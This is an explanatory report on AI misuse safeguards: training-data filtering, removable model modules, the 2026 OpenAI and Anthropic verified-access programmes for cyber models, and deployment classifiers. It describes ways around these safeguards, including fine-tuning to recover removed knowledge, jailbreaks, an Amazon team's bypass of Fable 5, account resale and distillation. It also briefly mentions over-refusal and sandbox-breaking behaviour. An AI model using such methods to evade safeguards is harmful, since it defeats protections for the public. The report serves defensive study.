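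The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

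Their retraining results are less encouraging than those of *Deep Ignorance*. To bring the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to normal on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, yet found a more than tenfold advantage. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much longer filtering lasts.

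Filtering can also affect refusals. Rathi and Radford found that after refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary questions. It seems to have learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar material, so a model may not need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

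Filtering training data only works for subjects the model can be kept ignorant of. Filtering out toxic language has sometimes made models easier to manipulate, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour. A filter can remove most sources of a precise scientific fact because few documents contain it, but rudeness or a willingness to obey doesn't depend on any such fact.

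Developers may be able to do more than leave text out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted normal training to push the weights away from predicting it. To match an unfiltered model, the resulting one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical papers as a model that was only filtered. This worked much better than the false documents did, although the test again used medicine and a small model.

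Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Other researchers then improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it isn't clear how much protection the filter gave.

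### A part that comes off

Filtering applies the same decision to every user, so a company that wanted to offer virology knowledge to vaccine researchers but not to the public would have to train two models. A company with many such subjects would have to train many. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that trains one model with removable parts.

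A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which contains a block of weights that does much of the processing. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a few much smaller blocks, or modules, beside it, one for each dual-use subject. If *h* is what enters the block, what leaves it is

core(*h*) + m₁ × module₁(*h*) + m₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the subject of each batch of text decides which weights change:

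- **On dual-use text,** the core and the matching module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
- **On general text,** the core always learns. In a fifth of batches, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core works equally well with modules on or off.

Most knowledge specific to virology therefore ends up in the virology module. Setting its m to 0 removes that knowledge, and the developer can delete the module before releasing the weights.

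Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with the alternatives using a measure called the compute ratio. They recorded how well an ordinary model predicted text on each subject throughout its training, and then found the point at which it was as good as the model under test:

compute ratio = ordinary model's training steps to match the tested model ÷ its steps to reach its own final level

A model that matches the ordinary one scores 1, and a model that only matches the ordinary one as it was halfway through training scores 0.5. A model with a safeguard should score near 1 on the subjects the safeguard is meant to keep and low on those it is meant to remove.

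The first test used very small models, with about 26 million parameters, and two million children's stories sorted by topic. Four of the topics, including alien encounters, stood in for dangerous knowledge.

| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
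| Branching, with full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, with small add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

*Compute ratios in the children's stories test.*

Branching means training a core model without the dual-use text and then fine-tuning a full copy or a small add-on for each subject. The unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics. Fine-tuning reversed this almost completely. The ratio can be as high as 0.77 for a "removed" topic because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. Given the opening of a story about a boy who wakes to a whirring noise, GRAM continued with an alien in the yard when the module was on and with tiny robots in the fields when it was off.

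The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million on each of four real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp is a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. GRAM and the small add-ons nearly matched separate filtered models on every measure, including resistance to fine-tuning. GRAM produced five versions in one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs. Fine-tuning again reversed most of the unlearning.

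GRAM's modules worked as well together as alone, so four of them give 16 possible combinations, while the add-ons generally interfered with each other. GRAM also coped better with missing labels than either filtering or the add-ons. When the researchers hid the subject of half the training text, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. They think a module that has specialised in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Tolerating missing labels could matter a lot in practice, because no company can label a web-sized collection perfectly.

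The fine-tuning attack was small, at about half a million tokens per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues say the smaller attack represents an attacker with limited means, and they expect a larger one to recover part of the removed knowledge, as it would with a filtered model. They also labelled text by its source, training the virology module on research papers and counting web pages about viruses as general text. Switching off the module therefore removed only what the papers had added.

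Whether GRAM is a model-level safeguard depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer deletes a module before release, an attacker has to retrain the weights to recover the module's knowledge. If the module stays on the company's servers, a single setting switches it on, and the protection depends on the rules about which users get access to the module.

### What small models can't show

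Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This time they kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. As the models grew, the removal had a larger effect on those three subjects but still did little harm to performance on virology and general text. Their explanation is that small models mostly learn general features of language, while larger ones also learn facts they can get only from specialist text. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew.

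These trends are promising, but the evidence is thin for the two largest model sizes, each of which the researchers ran only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure that they hadn't adjusted for. A dotted line in their graph shows their guess at the correct value.

Frontier models are far larger than the models in these experiments and may differ in ways that the results can't predict. A very capable model might work out a whole subject from the few documents the filter missed, or from a few pages that a user supplies. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and say that filtering could become less effective again at some size. They also found that larger models need less retraining to recover the filtered knowledge, as a share of the computing used to train them.

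None of these studies measured whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had only just passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and the GRAM study measured how well models predict text, not what they can do. This is a particular problem for cybersecurity, because a model that is bad at predicting security papers might still find flaws in software if it is good enough at programming, an ability few developers would remove. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the extensive further training that frontier developers do after the first phase would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

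### Whether safety is a property of the model

Even a durable safeguard may be in the wrong place. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that companies and governments expect too much of the model itself. Their argument about misuse has this structure:

1. Whether a use of a model is misuse depends on its context.
2. The model doesn't have that context, and an attacker can withhold it.
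3. So the model can't settle whether it is being misused.

They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, at the points where attackers use its outputs. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may mention only an urgent deadline. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the model is never shown, so the only way a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails. Disinformation can work similarly, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later.

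Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is bad however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images made without a person's consent, then corrected themselves because a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still think it can be worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes. This means a developer can sensibly block a whole category without knowing the context, as long as the harmless uses lost are not too valuable.

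Some dangerous knowledge may meet that condition. Few people need detailed help with the steps specific to a mass-casualty weapon, and a developer that removes this knowledge from a model doesn't have to work out who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. The filtering experiments suggest that developers can remove knowledge more selectively than that, at least in small models, but still imprecisely. For example, one of the six topics in WMDP-Bio is viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy.

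The first premise has held up well for individual requests. Its application to biology also fits the small laboratory trial of 2025, in which AI gave beginners no clear advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that the hard part was the laboratory work, not the information. Their 2024 judgment that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws has held up less well. By April 2026, a hosted model could complete the simulated 32-step network attack. Context still matters, because the same attack could be a crime or a test the company had paid for. But when one model can carry out the whole sequence, there are fewer later steps at which anyone else could notice the context and intervene.

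Agents weaken the second premise. A chatbot that writes one email sees almost no context, whereas an agent that breaks into a hospital's network has to read the hospital's files along the way and may learn enough to recognise the target and stop. It still can't tell from those files whether the hospital hired the user to test its defences, and an attacker can divide the work among several agents so that none of them sees much. The premise is less true of a long task than of a single question, but the lack of context is hardest to overcome when the user is deliberately hiding something.

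The third step follows for safeguards that depend on judging each request, such as refusal training. It doesn't apply to filtering, which involves no judgement about the user and limits what the model can provide to everyone. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

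How much to rely on safeguards in the model also depends on what other safeguards are available. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company hosting a closed model can watch for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests, which they consider much easier than making the model itself safe. The developer of a downloaded model can't do this. To prevent misuse after release, it has to build safeguards into the weights beforehand or not release them, and the most it can add may be an imperfect filter that takes an attacker time and money to get around. The other defences then depend on companies that had no say in the release, such as email providers and DNA manufacturers.

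## Safeguards on who gets access

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can turn people away, which the publisher of a downloadable model can't do. A clinic's programmer and a thief who has copied the clinic's code may type the same request, but the programmer can show where she works, while the thief would have to lie. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both came to depend on checks on who users are when releasing their strongest hacking models.

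### Lending a tool without giving it away

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice of letting people use a model without letting them copy it. A developer can do this by hosting the model and keeping the weights private, whereas publishing the weights allows both use and copying. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Publishing only part of a model doesn't achieve the same thing as controlling who gets access. Microsoft researchers released their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they were worried about offensive replies. Users couldn't get any text out of it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

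Structured access needs **use controls**, which limit who may use the model and for what. Some of these are purely procedural. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients could reject customers who want a diagnostic tool, instead of leaving medicine out of the training text. Structured access also needs **modification and reproduction controls**, which stop users from altering the model or building another like it. Without them, a customer who passes an identity check could make a copy that doesn't require one.

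OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. The company approved users and the applications outside developers built on the model, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

### What an applicant has to do

Suppose a hosted model's filters keep blocking the work of a small penetration testing firm, which breaks into clients' networks with their permission to find weak points. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, describes what the firm would have had to do in December 2026.

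The first step is an identity check. The applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the firm gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Next, the firm has to show that it does this work. An established firm needs only one outside credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and either a contract, a report or a client reference from the past year. Anthropic wants sources it can check itself and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

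The evidence determines the tier. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. The firm in the example would apply for Red Team Access and could use Defense Access while it waited, if it qualified. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks and on Defense Access alone within two days.

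An approved firm must attest that it checks its employees' backgrounds, controls their devices and uses sign-in methods that resist phishing. It can have at most 75 users. If it exceeds that limit on Anthropic's own developer platform, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit. This approval only allows the firm to test its own systems. Work for clients needs a separate approval, under which the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only the finished reports. Some activities, including extortion and physical damage, are prohibited in every tier.

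Anthropic's September 2026 approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, limits the customer to the uses described in its application and allows Anthropic to revoke or narrow the permission. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

These steps make lying harder, but they still rely heavily on trust. The background checks, for example, rest on the firm's own statement. Verifying someone's identity also doesn't reveal what they plan to do. A man with a clean record who plans to attack a hospital could apply for Defense Access under his real name and pass. But he would have to give the company his passport before committing the crime, which should deter anyone who worries about getting caught.

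### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI began by admitting users broadly. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for users willing to verify more about themselves. In April, TestingCatalog reported plans to expand the programme from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security project. Since August it has had two levels above ordinary use, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks.

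Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. It also turns off password sign-in on their accounts. Only approved organisations can apply for Red, which gives them models specialised for hacking. But OpenAI trained one of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse particularly risky requests, and SiliconANGLE reported that customers can't use it to look for weak points in systems in live use.

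Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which launched on 7 April 2026 and gave chosen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public couldn't use. The first members included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Tolomia reported about 50 organisations at launch and about 150 more in the expansion, all of which had to meet security criteria (2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran an early version of the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less capable models for vetted defenders. Anthropic announced the program's three current tiers on 6 October, and Glasswing's members moved into the highest (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*).

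| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, on some general models | For individuals, an identity check and a hardware key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models and authorised attacks | Stronger verification; GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval |
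| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws | Identity or business check |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit writing | Proof of offensive work; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Review together with the US government; up to 25 users |

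*The tiers as they stood in November and December 2026.*

Glasswing's 200 members are organisations, while the "thousands" that OpenAI counts in Daybreak are individual professionals, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If each of the 200 organisations filled the 25 places that the Specialized tier now allows, Glasswing would have 5,000 users. The main difference is that Glasswing's users work for organisations that Anthropic selected, whereas Daybreak also admits people who apply on their own.

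### One model, two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to serve both the public and vetted defenders with the same model, releasing Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a restricted group (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced the versions of 9 November, explains that the two names refer to one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or a similar programme for the life sciences.

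The arrangement combines a deployment-level safeguard, Fable's classifiers, with an access-level one, the application process that lets a customer avoid them. (GRAM, the method with removable modules, would instead make the split inside the weights.) When the classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research among the blocked tasks.

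When a classifier blocks an honest user by mistake, that user has to either use a weaker model or apply for special access, so the number of people who need special access depends on how precise the classifiers are. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before. That may be true, but the percentages alone aren't enough to confirm it, because blocks could have fallen if the filter became either more accurate or more lenient.

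A customer can also use Mythos without joining a verification programme. Since Mythos 5, businesses on an Enterprise plan have been able to run it inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This is close to Shevlane's original idea, because the customer gets one useful function of the model rather than an open-ended conversation with it. But it protects less than it seems to if a thief can scan stolen code.

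### Where the provider can't see

A condition such as "only test your own systems" has little effect if the provider never finds out when a customer breaks it. Some customers can't be admitted to a programme on normal terms because their arrangements prevent any monitoring. The next section covers how providers monitor for violations.

One such arrangement is **zero data retention**, under which the provider doesn't keep a customer's requests and answers. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it. In April 2026, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Members generally have to let it keep their data, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can continue to use that exemption for internal work. Anthropic therefore gives up some of its ability to check on these customers,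 whom it had already decided to trust.

Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a compromise in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic can still detect misuse. The company hoped to make it broadly available in autumn 2026, but in December its guide for applicants still described general availability as a future step. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, and a project with zero data retention must set up what the company calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

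Other companies' platforms create a similar gap. Anthropic said in October that Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using various developers' models, didn't yet support human review of automatic safety warnings. Only customers with an exemption from data retention could use the Cyber Verification Program there, because all others needed that review. On Cursor, a coding tool, approved customers can switch on the relaxed safeguards, but Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says that Anthropic sets all the terms and that Cursor takes on none of Anthropic's obligations. Zero data retention is off for those requests.

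Both companies are most careful about people they don't deal with directly. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak members build their access into products for their own customers, and has a separate programme for partners who want to do that. Anthropic began accepting applications for some defensive products between October and December, but only if the product's users can't direct the model or see its raw output.

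### Who lost access in 2026

The clearest withdrawals of access in 2026 affected whole groups of people rather than individual researchers a company had caught misusing a model.

The largest cutoff of access came in June, when the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after their unveiling. Anthropic took both models down for everyone, presumably because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Anthropic attributed the order to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to discover software flaws (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Under the order, Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept their access to the earlier Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, *Early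 users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

Both models were back by 1 July, Fable for everyone and Mythos for a select group of government-approved American organisations. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result for that technique, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

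The other withdrawal affected independent researchers. OpenAI planned to stop individuals from using Daybreak Blue through the API on 20 November (Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026)). Their API keys would still work, but the usual refusals would return. They could keep using Blue through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or move to a business account. For someone who had built an automatic scanner on the API, this was close to having their access revoked, even though OpenAI hadn't accused them of anything.

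In the same email, OpenAI told individual members that it would start training its models on their Blue sessions from 29 November, even if they had turned training off. Those sessions can contain unrepaired flaws. Infobae reports an immediate backlash and a second email promising a way to opt out. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays that customers can still opt out. Some specialists had already said they would leave. Conditions that are too demanding can drive away the defenders a programme was meant for.

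### Whether to admit many people or a few

Suppose q is the chance that the next person to pass the checks is an attacker, b is the benefit if they are a defender, and h is the harm if they are an attacker. Admitting them does more good than harm on average if

(1 − q) × b > q × h

If one in 10,000 people who pass is an attacker (an invented figure), admission is worthwhile as long as an attacker does less than 9,999 times as much harm as a defender does good. That condition is easily met if the worst outcome is a defaced website, but perhaps not if it is a long power cut in winter. A provider that offers more dangerous abilities needs a smaller q, and therefore stricter checks. Both companies accept this reasoning for tiers, but they have disagreed about how large b is for people outside the big institutions and how far their checks can reduce q.

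OpenAI says it wants to bring advanced security research to "organizations of every size, independent researchers, and open-source maintainers". The best argument for this is that no company can predict who will find the important flaws. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics startup, whose hobby is security. Through Daybreak Blue, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to examine some code in which he had once found a flaw and look for others as bad or worse. Two hours later, the model had found one that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported it, and the maintainers released a fix. He probably would not have had access if it had been limited to fifty large partners.

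But Justicz also said he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. His case shows that b can be large for a hobbyist and that q may be larger than OpenAI would like.

Anthropic's case for limiting access to a small group was about timing. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that the company considered robust safeguards against misuse an unsolved problem across the industry, and thought models with similar hacking ability could become more common within six to twelve months. If so, it made sense to start with organisations whose repairs would protect the most people, since a fix from Apple or Microsoft reaches millions of people who never use Mythos. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time the programme expanded, though a flaw still has to be repaired after it is found.

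Limiting access to a small group of strategic partners works best for popular software, because a small group can do most of the work of securing a few programs that everyone uses. But Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect AI to make it profitable to attack the many small, neglected systems that used not to be worth a hacker's time. The people who maintain those systems are unlikely to be chosen as partners. If most future damage is to those systems, limiting access would exclude the people who need to defend them.

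In practice, the two companies' access policies have moved towards each other. At the end of April, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. It had earlier been "dissing Anthropic" for its limits on Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AppSec Santa (2026). In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to only some of the organisations in Daybreak Red. Blue members still had the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic, meanwhile, had opened Mythos to individuals and aimed to decide on applications within two days. By December, an independent researcher could apply for relaxed safeguards on Anthropic's strongest cyber model but not on OpenAI's. This comparison is rough, since the two companies may relax their safeguards by different amounts.

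OpenAI's approach is not clearly more rule-based than Anthropic's. One of its criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which nobody could check against a document. Anthropic's list of accepted evidence for Red Team Access is easier to follow, but the company also considers less definite factors, such as the applicant's legal environment and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

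### Concentrated power and excluded defenders

Under either policy, a private company decides who may use one of the best tools for defending computers. That company may also supply or compete with the applicants. Companies that get access early can secure their products before their rivals can.

Shevlane anticipated this worry and replied that structured access doesn't have to concentrate power in technology companies, because they could let others make the decisions or governments could regulate them. The second option had an early trial in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, at the Trump administration's request, at first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The government also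 ran a "trusted partner" programme for early access to new models, but its workings were unclear, and The Information titled its report *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

Shevlane is right that companies needn't decide who gets access, but having a government decide can concentrate power even more. A customer whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, while one whom the Commerce Department shuts out has to look abroad or use an open-weight model. Published criteria and an independent appeals body would answer the objection better than changing who decides. Anthropic's offer to reconsider after seven days is useful, but it leaves the review to the company that made the original decision.

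Fernholz reports that security professionals who are denied access feel restricted while attackers use open-weight models with the refusals removed. Criteria such as accreditations and certificates favour established firms in rich countries, and freelancers can't get access to the offensive tiers.

Much everyday security work, such as reviewing one's own code, doesn't need special access. Approval can also be quick: the researcher behind AppSec Santa describes being blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. And a defender excluded by one provider may get in with another. ENISA, which lost its access to Anthropic's model in June, has used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. None of this helps a capable tester in a country that both companies consider risky. That person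 loses access for the sake of everyone else's safety, and the best justification is that a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong admission.

### Ways around the checks

For a model like Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues' target was to hold attackers to about 1.5% of the access that a public API gives. A provider whose checks admit 1% of would-be attackers would meet that target. But if each admitted attacker rents their account to two others, the figure rises to 3%, and the provider misses the target even though its checks rejected 99% of would-be attackers.

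Both companies prohibit **resale** and have built defences against **stolen accounts**. OpenAI's hardware keys make a stolen password useless. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access no longer allows long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. Resale is harder to stop, because the owner of a hardware key can still type in somebody else's requests. **Insiders** are even harder to stop, because an employee of an approved firm has a real login and a plausible reason to use it. Limiting the number of users reduces the opportunities for misuse.

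There is little public evidence of these failures. The companies' rules show what they fear, but not how often it happens. The same is true of **false identities**. Justicz's driving licence suggests that a forger might have gained access easily, at least before OpenAI introduced the hardware-key requirement, but Justicz was using his real identity.

There is better evidence that people try to reproduce models through the interface. In **distillation**, someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries less about lost business than about a copy that has the dangerous abilities and none of the restrictions, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за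 рисков кибератак* (2026). Shevlane's reproduction controls are supposed to prevent distillation, but doing so completely is difficult because every useful answer can also be used as a training example.

**Stolen weights** would defeat every check at once, because the thief could use the model as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents in an authorised test and reached some of Anthropic's internal data in less than twelve hours, including salary information and Slack messages about advanced models. It got in through other companies' business software, after several days of trying to find a way into Anthropic's own. Anthropic said the test had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and that it had closed the routes. The test showed a weakness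 in Anthropic's peripheral systems, but it is not evidence that anyone could have taken the weights, which a sensible developer guards far more closely.

An attacker doesn't need any of these methods if an **open-weight model** can already do what he wants. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail once such models are widely available, and that even restricted models can leak or be imitated. Their position paper supports this claim more with reasoning than with cases. The reasoning is sound for any ability that a downloadable model already has. For abilities that so far exist only in hosted models, the checks still delay attackers, as described earlier, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

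Zhuo and colleagues also want to keep access controls. They want defenders to build AI agents that can attack, to learn what attacks to expect. They propose confining those agents to audited test networks and releasing only defensive versions trained on the findings. Someone would still have to decide who may use the test networks.

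## Safeguards in the system around the model

Deployment-level safeguards are part of the software around a hosted model. They let the provider see what customers do with the model, which is the only way to find out whether a customer who has passed the identity checks keeps to the rules. They can also cut off an answer, slow down an account or keep an agent off the open internet, and they cover the many ordinary users whom nobody vetted. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without these safeguards.

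### What runs around a model

Some of these safeguards act on one request at a time. Classifiers check the request and the answer, and rate limits cap how much an account can send in a minute. When the model is part of an agent, tool permissions determine which operations it may carry out, and network isolation determines which other computers it can reach.

Other safeguards work more slowly. The provider logs requests and answers, and software searches each account's history for suspicious patterns. Employees review some of what the software finds, and the provider may then warn or suspend the customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes responses ranging from blocking or changing a single answer to reporting a user to the police in severe cases.

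The simplest classifier is an ordinary language model prompted to classify a text as harmful or not. It is easy to set up, but running a second large model on every request is slow and expensive. A developer can instead train a smaller model for the task, which takes more work at the start but costs less to run. The cheapest option is a linear probe, which computes a single score from the intermediate numbers that the main model produces while answering. However, according to the Forum, developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model.

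### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and that a filter catches 90% of misuses and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests (all three numbers are invented). A million requests then produce these results:

| | Misuses | Legitimate requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 0.9%. The rest are triggered by innocent requests, which far outnumber misuses. If each alarm took an employee five minutes to review, a service with a million requests a day would need about 105 people working eight hours a day to find those 90 misuses.

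Catching more misuses barely raises the share of alarms that are correct, which would still be only 1% if the filter caught all 100. Lowering false alarms from 1% to 0.05% of legitimate requests, with the catch rate still at 90%, would raise that share to about 15%.

Whether 0.9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the flagged request only goes to a better classifier for a second check, an honest user may never notice. Wrongly refusing a request is annoying, and wrongly suspending an account could stop a company's work for days. A provider therefore needs much stronger evidence to suspend an account than to check a request again.

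### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published detailed tests of two generations of classifiers, both aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To build the first, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content in what they call a constitution. It permits high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model produced example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known tricks for evading safeguards. They then trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model produces it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

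The main target was the universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reason that a beginner trying to make a weapon would need many detailed, correct answers, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little help.

In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype guarded by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a success, but it relied on a mistake in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. A good classifier can therefore fail because of how a company connects it to the rest of its software.

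The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. In automated tests, a model with the new classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. These figures are often quoted together with the 3,000 hours of human attacks, but those attacks were on the prototype.

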